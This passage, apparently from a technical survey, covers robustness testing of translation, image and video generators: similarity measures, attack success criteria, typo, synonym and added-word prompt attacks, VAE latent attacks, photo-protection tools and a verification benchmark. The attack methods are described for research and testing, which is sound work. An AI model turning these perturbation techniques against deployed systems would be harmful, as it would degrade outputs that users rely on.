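VSI, a hand-designed measure that gives more weight to eye-catching regions, does better than DreamSim on distorted photographs but much worse on PIPAL. The PIPAL result is the better guide for testing a generator, because doing well on blur and compression does not show that a measure can compare two generated images.

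Wang and colleagues generated about 24,000 sets of three images and asked people which image in each set differed most from the other two in a specific respect, such as lighting, pose or background. They collected about a million answers. Two people chosen at random gave the same answer 67.5 percent of the time, while guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. LPIPS matched people's answers in 46.2 percent of cases and DreamSim in 50.5 percent, but both were at a disadvantage because neither can take the specified respect into account.

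The strongest general-purpose judge in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 58.4 percent even though it could read the question. Later models may do better. A smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on their own data came within 2.8 points of the human figure, but it was 10 points behind on outputs from 17 image-processing and generation programs it had not seen. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose images that are hard to compare, and they warn that their annotators do not represent all viewers.

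When a third of people's answers differ, no single δ can suit everybody, however good the measure is. *CLPIPS* (2026) argues that existing measures still miss judgements specific to a task or user, so it adapts LPIPS to rankings that people gave while regenerating images from prompts.

### What a test needs and what a proof needs

A tester needs a measure that has matched human judgement on outputs like the ones under test, and a threshold δ set using such outputs. One way to set δ is to show people pairs of outputs at various distances and see where they stop accepting them as similar. The resolution and the version of the scoring network then have to stay fixed, or δ may no longer mark that point. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine measures side by side because individual measures disagree and can be attacked, and a generator test can do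 the same with little extra effort.

Falsification, the search for inputs that break the property, can tolerate a measure that sometimes rates similar outputs as different, because a person can compare the two outputs and discard a false alarm. If the measure rates different outputs as similar, the error stays hidden unless the tester also inspects a sample of the thousands of outputs that passed.

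A certificate covers outputs that nobody will ever see, so every property its proof uses must hold without exception. The measure must always return the same value for the same pair, which rules out a judge that samples its answers. It should be symmetric, although Kumar and Goldstein point out that a proof can replace an asymmetric distance with the sum or the maximum of its two directions. It may assign distance 0 to unequal outputs, but it must satisfy the triangle inequality, or a relaxed version with a known γ, for all triples. In a check of 171.4 million triples, the full JLD measure broke the ordinary inequality at most 107 times per million, by 3.6 percent at worst. A tester can ignore violations this rare and small, but they invalidate a proof that relies on the inequality. Dropping JLD's cosine term leaves a distance that provably always satisfies it.

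Some proof methods also have to track a whole set of images through the similarity measure, which adds a second network to the one being examined. If the measure has a known Lipschitz constant, the prover only has to multiply by it. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that every Lipschitz function is continuous, so a classifier that outputs more than one label cannot be Lipschitz. The same is true of a judge that outputs only "similar" or "different", so a prover would need the continuous score behind its output.

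No proof links the similarity score to what people see. LipSim's theorem guarantees that a small change in pixels causes a small change in score. A certificate for a generator instead needs a small score to mean a small visible difference, and the only evidence for that comes from experiments with people. Pixel distance comes closest to avoiding this problem, because two pictures that differ by less than one brightness level everywhere look the same to anyone. But a generator held to that limit would fail for drawing the same dog in slightly warmer light.

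## Machine translation: small edits and changed meaning

Machine translation was one of the first settings in which researchers had to define robustness for free text. Most sentences have several correct translations, and, as with image prompts, a small edit to the input can change its meaning. The main definitions date from 2019 and 2020, when neural translators were either recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, or early Transformers, which process all its words together. The error rates from those years were measured on systems that are now long out of date.

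### Weighing damage to the output against damage to the input

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Attackers at the time mostly measured how badly the translation suffered. Their example is changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", which is a good attack by that standard because the translation changes, even though a correct translator should change it.

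Both are matters of degree, so their criterion compares two amounts of damage. Let x be the source sentence, x' the edited version, f the translator and y a reference translation of x written by a person. The score s_src(x, x') gives the similarity of the two source sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, and s_tgt gives the similarity between a translation and y. The relative loss in the translation is

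d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, f(x)) − s_tgt(y, f(x'))) / s_tgt(y, f(x)),

or 0 if the edit does not lower the score. The attack succeeds if

S = s_src(x, x') + d_tgt > 1.

This is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src, meaning that the translation has lost more than the source has. The table shows four cases with invented scores.

| Edit | Source similarity | Translation score, before and after | Relative loss | S |
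|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A typing error | 0.90 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| An unrelated word | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| "Not" inserted, and translated correctly | 0.92 | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.15 | 1.07 |

The typing error and the unrelated word damage the translation equally, but only the typing error counts as a successful attack, because it changes the source less.

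The last row shows how the formula can go wrong. Adding "not" barely changes a similarity score based on shared letters, so source similarity stays high. The translator correctly adds a negation, which moves its output away from a reference written for the old sentence, and the formula counts the correct translation as a failure. A measure that tracked meaning would avoid this. If it gave the two source sentences a similarity of 0.2, and the translation's score fell from 1 to 0.2, S would be 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the attack would not succeed.

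Dividing by the original score makes results comparable across languages, but it also makes the same absolute drop count for more against a weaker translator. However, if a translator's output never resembles the reference, its d_tgt is always 0, so no attack on it can succeed, just as no attack can succeed on an image generator that ignores its prompt.

To choose a similarity measure, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations, from 0 (completely different meaning or nonsense) to 5 (same meaning, both sentences well formed). They compared the ratings with three automatic measures: BLEU, which counts shared runs of words; METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems; and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. chrF correlated best with the ratings. In French, its correlation was 0.586, against 0.440 for METEOR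 and 0.415 for BLEU. In English, the correlations were 0.497 for chrF, 0.478 for METEOR and 0.357 for BLEU, and the difference between chrF and METEOR was not statistically significant. Counting characters helps with typing errors, because BLEU counts a misspelled word as an entirely different word.

Better measures than chrF are now available. *REBEAL* (2026) found that chrF failed in 98 percent of cases where a corrupted translation named the wrong entity, such as a person or a place. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports that the best language-model judges at WMT26, the 2026 round of an annual translation evaluation, reached a correlation of about 0.74 with human scores for individual passages. The correlation was 0.60 for chrF and 0.61 for COMET-22, a network trained to score translations.

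Michel and colleagues used chrF to compare three attacks, each of which changed three words per sentence. The first could substitute any word in the vocabulary, the second only words with similar embeddings, and the third only misspellings made by swapping letters inside a word, or by repeating the last letter where a swap did not work. Against a recurrent French-to-English model that worked on whole words, the unrestricted attack caused the largest relative loss, 0.256, but it changed the source so much that S was just under 1. Letter swaps caused a loss of 0.236 and left the source far more intact, so S was 1.10. The similar-word attack had an S of only 0.93. Letter swaps were the only attack whose average S was consistently above 1 across models and languages.

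One of their examples of a failed attack shows the limits of chrF. Letter swaps turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". Any French reader would understand the misspelled sentence, but the translation lost the month. The chrF similarity between the two source sentences was only 0.54, because two typing errors affect much of a short sentence, while the loss measured in the translation was zero.

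The distinction between the two kinds of edit also matters for training. Michel and colleagues retrained the model on attacked sentences, each paired with the original sentence's reference translation. When they used only letter swaps, the relative loss under that attack fell from 23.6 to 15.7 percent, and quality on clean text barely changed. When they used only unrestricted attacks, quality on clean text fell by 2.3 chrF points and the relative loss from letter swaps rose to 25.7 percent. They attribute the drop in quality to training examples in which the attack changed the source's meaning, so the reference was no longer a correct translation.

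### Comparing sentence structures

The success formula needs a human translation of every test sentence. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) presents a test that needs no human translations, so it can use any text from the web. The test assumes that replacing one word in a source sentence with a similar word should not change the grammatical structure of the translation.

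The test hides one noun or adjective in a sentence and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to generate replacements that suit the context. It keeps the replacements with the same part of speech as the hidden word, makes a variant of the sentence with each, and translates the original and all the variants. A parser then lists the grammatical relations in each translation, such as which word is the subject of which verb. The test compares two translations by counting each type of relation in both and adding up the differences. If the total exceeds a threshold, it reports the original together with the variants that differ most.

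For example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When "tall" replaced "smart", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The translation left out the people, which changed its set of grammatical relations.

He and colleagues ran the test on 200 sentences from CNN articles, translated from English to Chinese. Of about 92 reports for Google Translate, 64 contained a real translation error in the original or in the most divergent variant, a precision of 69.5 percent. For Bing Microsoft Translator, 70 of 100 reports did. Comparing the translations as character strings lowered precision to 55 percent for Google and 59 percent for Bing. A higher threshold raised precision to 86 percent for Bing but produced fewer reports.

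These counts overstate instability, because a report counted as correct even if the only error was in the translation of the original sentence. The original translations contained 55 distinct errors for Google and 60 for Bing, which a tester could have found without making any variants. The better evidence that a small edit can break a translation is that the three most divergent variants in each report added 79 errors for Google and 66 for Bing that did not appear in the originals.

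About three reports in ten were false alarms. Some came from odd variants, such as "on the fact" in place of "on the way", and others from parser mistakes. The rest arose because a sentence can have several correct translations with different structures, as with "10 years from now" and "after 10 years". The test can also miss errors that leave the structure unchanged. If a translator rendered "tall" as "short", the distance would be 0.

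Structure-invariant testing is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected, without requiring the tester to know the right output. False alarms are a general problem for metamorphic testing in language tasks, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) attributes them to the ambiguity of language.

### Counting unnecessary changes

Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, avoided misspellings altogether. They made about 10,000 variations of standard English and German test sentences using four kinds of edit:

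- deleting a common adverb, such as "now"
- raising a number by 1 to 5, so that "30 years ago" becomes "31 years ago"
- inserting a common word that often appears in the same context
- changing the gender of a person, as from "he" to "she"

Most of these edits change the meaning a little, so the translation should change too, but only in the corresponding place. Fadaee and Monz measured the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one translation into the other, and the span, which is the stretch between the first and last change. They counted both in subword units, the word fragments that the models process, and called a change major if both figures were above 10. Major changes occurred in 18 percent of the recurrent model's translations and 13 percent of the Transformer's.

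The study's headline figures, 26 percent for the recurrent model and 19 percent for the Transformer, are the share of variations in which the edit changed the quality of the translation. Annotators judged this by comparing 400 randomly chosen pairs of translations with the sources and references. In one case, a German sentence reported an accident involving a coach with 43 senior citizens on board. When the number was changed to 45, the translation described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

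A change in quality can also be an improvement, so these are not rates of new errors. Quality is also difficult to judge. *Hy-MT3* reports a test with Chinese and English in which ten trained annotators chose the better of two translations and agreed with an expert-revised standard on only 54.7 percent of pairs on average. Some of the changes that Fadaee and Monz's annotators saw may reflect this difficulty. But the bus accident example does not depend on fine judgement, and it shows that a routine edit could make a translation system of that period produce nonsense.

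### When a correct translation has to change

A translation should change when a small edit changes the meaning, such as replacing 43 passengers with 45. Requiring identical output makes sense only when the edits preserve meaning, and even then it would forbid harmless rewording. When Fadaee and Monz changed a street number in one sentence, "the US" became "the United States" elsewhere in the translation. Their annotators marked rewording in that sentence as unexpected but found no change in quality.

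Allowing only the edited word to change is also too strict, because changing one word can require grammatical changes elsewhere in the sentence. In French, "he is happy" is "il est content" and "she is happy" is "elle est contente", so changing the pronoun also changes the adjective. In German, "today I work" is "heute arbeite ich", but removing "today" reverses the verb and pronoun to give "ich arbeite". Even sentence structure may have to change. "I am tired" is "je suis fatigué" in French, but "I am hungry" is "j'ai faim", literally "I have hunger". A structure-invariant test could flag that pair although both translations are correct.

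A machine translation system can also fail by giving the same translation to source sentences with different meanings. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists pathological invariance, a 2020 method that looks for such cases, among the successors of structure-invariant testing.

How a model should translate damaged input depends on the user. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) scrambled the word order of source sentences and distinguished robust models, which translate as if the order were intact, from faithful ones, which keep the disorder in the translation. The models it tested tended to be robust. Someone reading a hurried message would want that, but a teacher using a translator to see a pupil's mistakes would not. The paper also suggests that a robust model may be hallucinating a translation of a sentence that was not in the input.

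The basic requirement for translation is therefore a conformity property, namely that each output correctly translates its own input. When nobody can check correctness directly, an output-similarity property is a useful substitute. Its input neighbourhood must then contain only edits that preserve meaning, and its distance must ignore rewording.

### Newer translators under noise

Machine translation systems have become much more tolerant of typing errors since 2020. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared OPUS, a family of small models each trained on one language pair, with three larger systems: NLLB, a translator for 202 languages; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI. They put errors into 10 to 100 percent of the words and fitted a straight line to the fall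 in COMET score. The table shows each system's predicted loss in points, based on that line, when translating from English to French with an error in every word.

| System | Score on clean text | Two letters swapped | Letter missing | Letter doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
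| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The systems are within about a point of each other on clean text, so ordinary benchmarks would not have shown these differences. Peters and Martins gave COMET the clean source sentence, so it scored each translation against what the writer had intended. The open models had no special training for robustness. Size alone does not explain the gain, since two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters reacted very differently to swapped letters. The gain was also not uniform, as GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points when translating Korean with swapped letters into English.

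Peters and Martins also translated social media posts and versions that people had corrected. From Spanish to English, NLLB's two translations shared more words than Tower's, with overlap scores of 88.0 and 85.5. But NLLB's estimated quality fell more on the uncorrected posts, by 2.4 points compared with 2.0 for Tower. NLLB was therefore more robust than Tower by output similarity but less robust by loss of translation quality.

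More recent measurements still show losses in small language models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They imitated human typing by using each language's keyboard layout and keeping the first letter of every word. They also left numbers unchanged so that an error could not alter a fact. For a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the translation score fell from 35.4 with one error per ten words to 29.7 with seven. When the same kinds of error were placed without regard to the keyboard, it fell about twice as much, from 35.5 to 24.2. A robustness figure for typing errors therefore depends heavily on how the tester generates the errors. Gemma models were also more robust when translating from English than into it. These results are weak evidence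 about the much larger flagship models of late 2026.

Changes other than typing errors can also make a translator fail. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English texts to make them harder to translate. The average COMET score of two dedicated translators, NLLB and a Helsinki model, fell from 0.63 to 0.48, although the rewrites contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals. Because the training used a COMET model as its target, the rewriter could have learned to lower the score without making the translations worse. However, human judges also found NLLB's German translations of the rewrites substantially worse.

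It is less clear that these rewrites would count as attacks under the 2019 criterion. A fall from 0.63 to 0.48 is a relative loss of 0.24, so to qualify, the source similarity would have to be above 0.76. Zogaj and colleagues gave full reward for meaning to any rewrite whose embedding similarity to the original was at least 0.70, and preserving meaning was not an explicit goal. But they scored each translation against its own rewritten source, so a translator was not penalized for correctly translating a changed meaning. Their result shows that the two translators do worse on harder text, not that they treat equivalent sentences inconsistently.

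Tencent designed its newest translators partly to tolerate misread characters and missing text in words extracted from images. *Hy-MT3* reports the best result among models of comparable size on translating such text. Mistakes on ordinary text are still common. In 5,000 real-world samples, 56 percent of the outputs of Tencent's previous 30-billion-parameter model had at least one accuracy problem, and the new version reduced the share with mistranslations by 43 percent. Because errors are this common, a mistranslation after an edit is evidence of instability only if the translator got the original sentence right.

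## Image and video generators under deliberate small changes

An attacker can disturb a translation model only by editing text, but can disturb an image or video generator by changing the prompt, a photograph that someone wants to edit or animate, or a picture that the model compresses and rebuilds. Most of the evidence comes from falsification. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists eight robustness studies of these models. Seven attack a model, and the eighth, *ProTIP* by Zhang and colleagues, verifies a model's robustness statistically.

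### Pictures that decode into other pictures

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. The vector is much shorter than the image, so two people who share a VAE can save bandwidth by sending vectors instead of images. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, describe an attack in which the sender picks a picture of a kitten that the attacker has subtly altered, and the receiver's decoder could then produce a request for money.

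They attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs, which add a second network during training to make the rebuilt images more realistic. To find an altered image x* near the original image x, the search minimises λ·L(x, x*) plus an attack loss, where L is the distance between the two images and λ sets how much that distance counts. The input neighbourhood therefore has no fixed radius. They defined three attack goals and tested them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

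| Attack | Goal | Average Euclidean change | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A classifier that reads the latent vector reports the target digit | 3.36 | 277 s |
| Output | The rebuilt image matches the rebuilt target image | 3.68 | 734 s |
| Latent | The latent vector matches that of the target | 2.96 | 236 s |

A change of 2.96 is about a tenth of the brightness range at a typical pixel. Kos and colleagues measured success by encoding each rebuilt image again and checking whether the classifier's output was now the target digit.

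The classifier attack fooled the classifier almost every time, but often failed to change the rebuilt image as intended. When the target was a 4, none of the rebuilt images counted as a 4. The latent attack did better when its target was the average latent vector of a digit. It turned other digits into a 0 in 96 to 100 percent of cases, but turned a 0 into a 1 in only 11 percent. The models were much more robust to random noise, which did not significantly alter the rebuilt images even when it was the same size as the adversarial changes.

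Some of the failures probably came from the scoring. When the target was one particular picture of an 8, the success rate was zero for every starting digit. Yet every rebuilt image had changed class except those that started as a 0. Most likely, the classifier labeled the rebuilt target itself as a 0.

On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 images rebuilt after the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 after the output attack. However, in a sample of 12 altered inputs, two already looked like zeros, so drawing a zero from them would not be a failure of the decoder, and two more could be read either way.

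The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes other early experiments, by Tabacof and colleagues, in which autoencoders were much harder to attack than classifiers. According to Kos and colleagues, when Tabacof's team tried to attack the output directly, the rebuilt pictures only became blurrier.

### Prompts with a few wrong characters

Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by an embedding of the prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it with three kinds of error that people might make when writing a prompt such as "a red ball": typing errors ("a rde ball"), look-alike characters ("a rêd ball") and sound-alike words ("a read ball").

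They looked for a prompt c' close to the original prompt c that moves the whole distribution of images as far as possible:

maximise D(p(x|c'), p(x|c)) subject to d(c, c') ≤ ε.

Here p(x|c) is the distribution of images x for prompt c, D measures the difference between two distributions, and d measures the difference between two prompts. Since the distributions can't be written down explicitly, the attack estimates D from images sampled for each prompt. One version uses maximum mean discrepancy on image embeddings, and another uses a t-test on how well the images match the original text.

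The search deletes each word in turn to see which one affects the images most. It then makes five random edits to that word and keeps the most damaging edit. It repeats this with the next word until D reaches a threshold or the search runs out of steps.

Gao and colleagues attacked 400 prompts from four sources. With the t-test, the attack averaged two to three character edits for typing errors and about five to six for sound-alikes. Three people rated how well the images fitted the original prompt, and an attack counted as successful if the rating fell by more than one point. The success rate was 76 to 86 percent with the t-test and 70 to 84 percent with maximum mean discrepancy, although the paper's summary gives a minimum of 75 percent.

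These rates exclude prompts whose rating rose by more than one point after the edit. If 60 of 100 prompts got worse, 20 got better and 20 stayed about the same, the formula would give 60/80, or 75 percent. Some edits also change the request, which is a more basic objection. In discussing an attack that uses the same three kinds of error, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) raises the question of whether the image should be expected to change when the prompt's keywords do.

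The objection applies even more to *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which replaces three characters of a prompt and appends three more. It searches for the prompt whose embedding is least similar to the original's, which requires access to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, but not to the rest of the model.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts of the form "A photo of [class name]", the attack lowered the average CLIPScore from 0.279 to 0.149 (without the usual factor of 100). The Fréchet inception distance between generated images and real photographs rose from 18.5 to 118.9. On longer prompts, CLIPScore fell from 0.318 to 0.253. Xia and colleagues give no success rate, and the averages do not show how many prompts failed.

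An attacker who can replace three characters can erase a short noun, such as "hen" in "A photo of a hen", leaving no way to tell from the prompt what the user wanted. The results suggest that such damage matters. On short prompts, replacing three characters alone lowered CLIPScore to 0.163, while appending three characters alone lowered it only to 0.259. On long prompts, appending characters alone did not lower it.

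The attack would also fail the translation criterion of Michel and colleagues, which requires the output to lose more meaning than the input. On short prompts, the similarity between the original and edited text was 0.185 and the relative loss in CLIPScore was 0.47. These add up to 0.65, well below the required 1. This calculation is harsh on the attack, because the text similarity comes from the same kind of encoder that the attack was designed to fool.

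Xia and colleagues attribute Stable Diffusion's fragility mainly to its text encoder. Gao and colleagues conclude that their attack misled the diffusion process as well, but they are inconsistent about which kind of attack had the steeper slope in the supporting measurements.

### The TrustGen robustness score

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, present TrustGen, a benchmark that makes edits intended to preserve a prompt's meaning. Unlike the attacks, it does not search for the most harmful edit. If s is the CLIPScore before the edit and s' the CLIPScore after it, the robustness score is

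(1 − |s − s'| / s) × 100.

A higher score means a smaller change, although one sentence in the paper says the opposite. Eight text-to-image models scored between 92.98 (Playground 2.5) and 94.77 (Kolors), with DALL-E 3 at 94.42.

Because the formula uses an absolute value, a better match after an edit lowers the robustness score just as a worse match does. DALL-E 3's average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 32.97 to 33.16. Those averages would give a robustness score of 99.4, so the published 94.42 presumably averages the changes for individual prompts. Some of these changes may be due to the seed rather than the edit, and the published scores include no comparison with repeated runs of an unedited prompt.

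TrustGen compares each image with a text but does not compare the two images with each other, so it measures a form of conformity. A model can therefore score 100 even if it draws a stone arch for "a bridge at night" and a steel suspension bridge when the prompt has a typing error. A designer who wants to correct the prompt and keep the same bridge would need an output-similarity test.

The table compares average CLIPScores from the three studies, all on a 0-to-100 scale. The studies used different models, prompts and versions of CLIP, so only large gaps in score mean much.

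| Edits | Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGen | DALL-E 3 | 33.0 | 33.2 | +0.6% |
| TrustGen | Playground 2.5 | 33.6 | 32.3 | −4.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, typing errors, ChatGPT prompts | Stable Diffusion | 27.6 | 23.2 | −15.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, typing errors, DiffusionDB prompts | Stable Diffusion | 29.2 | 22.7 | −22.2% |
| Xia and colleagues, long prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 31.8 | 25.3 | −20.4% |
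| Xia and colleagues, short prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.9 | 14.9 | −46.6% |

The attacks caused much larger drops than TrustGen's edits. Searching for harmful edits should cause larger drops, but the attacks also targeted older models.

### Photographs protected against editing

Someone who posts a photograph online may want to stop strangers from editing it with AI. Protection tools try to make the generator fail by adding changes to the photograph that are too small to notice. PhotoGuard can push the photograph's latent vector towards that of another image, much like the latent attack on VAEs, or push the edited result towards a target such as a black picture. Mist and Glaze protect artworks in a similar way.

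In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) tested all three tools against Stable Diffusion 1.5. They edited protected and unprotected copies of each picture with the same prompts, using five seeds, and measured how well the results matched the prompt. Some prompts were close to the original caption, such as changing a girl entering a wooden cabin to a boy entering a brick house, and others were far from it, such as two cats on a couch. The table shows how often the protected copy's edit matched the prompt at least as well as the unprotected copy's. PAC-S++ is another score for how well an image fits a text.

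| Protection and task | By CLIPScore | By PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompts | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompts | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, change of style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, change of style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, change of style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If protection made no difference to the match, these figures would be about 50 percent, or slightly more because ties count. The figures for Mist and Glaze are close to that, while PhotoGuard often made style changes follow the prompt better. Tang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the editor replaces noisy areas with content from the prompt, so added noise gives it more to replace.

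However, a better match with the prompt does not prove that protection failed. If the editor discarded the girl in the photograph and drew two cats from scratch, the match could improve even though her image had not been misused. Tang and colleagues report that the edited pictures looked realistic and kept some of the original content, but their main scores measure only the match with the text. Comparing each edited picture with the original would show how much of the photograph survived.

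Protection may work better against models that turn a photograph into a video. *Anti-I2V* (2026) shows examples from CogVideoX and Open-Sora 1.2 in which its changes altered the person's face and distorted the whole video. Earlier methods mostly caused slight blurring and colour shifts. In DynamiCrafter, another such model, *Anti-I2V*'s changes also distorted the colours so severely that the output was unrecognisable.

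### Video: missing subjects and missing motion

A video generator can make errors that no single frame shows, such as a runner who never moves. In *T2VAttack*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) measured two kinds of damage from small prompt edits. The semantic score is the similarity between the original prompt and the whole video, as computed by a network trained on videos and text. The motion score adds up how far the picture content moves between neighbouring frames.

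One attack replaces up to three important words with synonyms. The other tests 64 candidate words by generating videos, then adds one of them to the start of the prompt. The table shows average scores before and after each attack.

| Model | Semantic: original | Synonyms | Added word | Motion: original | Synonyms | Added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
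| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

Changing "drinking" to "drink" in "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" made the panda disappear from CogVideoX's video. This is a clear failure because the meaning is still obvious. Other examples are less convincing. The synonym attack replaced "panda" with "ailurus", the scientific name for the red panda's genus, so a model would be marked down for correctly showing a red panda. The other attack produced "microwave a dog running happily", which no longer asks for the same video. Nouns were especially common among the added words that lowered the semantic score most.

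A larger search also made the attack more effective. On ModelScope, the semantic score fell by 11.9 points when the attack tried 8 added words and by 25.1 when it tried 64. A user who adds one random word should expect a smaller drop than either. Li and colleagues chose prompts on which all four models had scored well, to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary failures. If the original scores came from the same videos used for that selection, some of the fall could be a return to normal performance.

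The motion score measures how much movement a video contains but does not measure whether the right objects move. A lower score is not always a fault, since a correct video of "a car slowing down to stop" should become still. Some successful motion attacks on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo only made the moving objects smaller or reduced movement in the background.

Attacks on image generators did not transfer well to video generators. Li and colleagues adapted one that adds five characters to a prompt to shift its embedding, and it lowered the semantic score by at most 3.3 points. The size of this shift had almost no correlation with the damage to the video, so a tester cannot rely on the text encoder alone to find bad prompts.

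*Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* (2025) studies how random caption errors affect video quality. In one caption about a sales manager handing over keys, the error changes "the keys" to "atoii keys". The paper evaluates the videos with Fréchet video distance, SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, which do not measure whether the video shows the manager handing over the keys.

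Some video generators are also sensitive to their own earlier output, because they produce each block of frames from the blocks before it. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) tests output similarity under a fixed seed by altering part of the video history while keeping the later random draws the same. It then subtracts the later frames of the original video from those of the altered one, and compares the effect with that of random noise of the same size. The published images amplify the pixel differences four or eight times, so they do not show by themselves whether a viewer would notice the change.

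### Checking the order of events

A video can contain every requested object and action but show them in the wrong order. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeuS-V to detect this. A language model translates the prompt into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each statement in the formula, such as "the cyclist turns", is true in each short sequence of frames. NeuS-V combines these estimates into a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities for moving between them. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula.

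For example, suppose the prompt asks for a cyclist who signals and then turns. If the model's confidence is 90 percent for a signal in the first sequence, 80 percent for a turn in the second, and zero for either action elsewhere, the probability that the signal comes before the turn is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the video runs backwards, the turn comes first and the probability is 0. Averaging separate scores for each sequence would give the same result in both directions.

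Sharan and colleagues report that NeuS-V's correlation with human ratings was more than five times that of existing measures. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses the same kind of probability as feedback to improve generated videos. In both cases, the formal check is only as reliable as the two models that supply the formula and the probabilities. If the vision-language model mistakes a wave for a turn signal, the model checker's result will be wrong even though its calculation is correct.

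NeuS-V verifies one finished video against one prompt, so its result is not a certificate for nearby prompts. No published certificate appears to cover a neighbourhood of inputs to a video generator. Testing every nearby prompt is rarely practical. HunyuanVideo takes up to 50 minutes to generate a video at its highest quality, so generating one for each of the 1,000 prompts made by replacing one letter of a forty-letter prompt could take almost 35 days.

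## A small image generator in the neural network verification competition

Certificates exist for image generators, but only for small ones. Every year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared programs that try to prove properties of networks. The organisers run all the programs on the same problems, using rented hardware of equal cost. Most of the problems concern classifiers, so in 2023 three researchers at Stony Brook University, Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, contributed a set about an image generator. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes this benchmark, which the competition was still using in 2026.

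### The cGAN benchmark

The generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). It takes five numbers, the requested distance to a vehicle ahead and four noise values that control the surroundings, and produces an image of the view from a car's camera. In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This discriminator outputs a score for how real each image looks and an estimate of the distance to the vehicle.

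Write G for the generator, D for the discriminator's distance estimate, and c₀ and z₀ for the centres of the permitted requests and noise values. The property is

|D(G(c, z)) − c₀| ≤ δ whenever |c − c₀| ≤ ε and z lies in a small box around z₀,

where δ is slightly larger than ε. With invented numbers, if the request lies between 19.9 and 20.1 metres, the distance read back from the picture must lie between 19.8 and 20.2 metres. The input neighbourhood is a box in five dimensions.

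Each instance of the benchmark consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The 2026 version has 21 instances on eight networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The pictures measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Some networks are convolutional and others are vision transformers, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The time limits add up to six hours, an average of about 17 minutes per instance.

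### Bound propagation on a two-pixel picture

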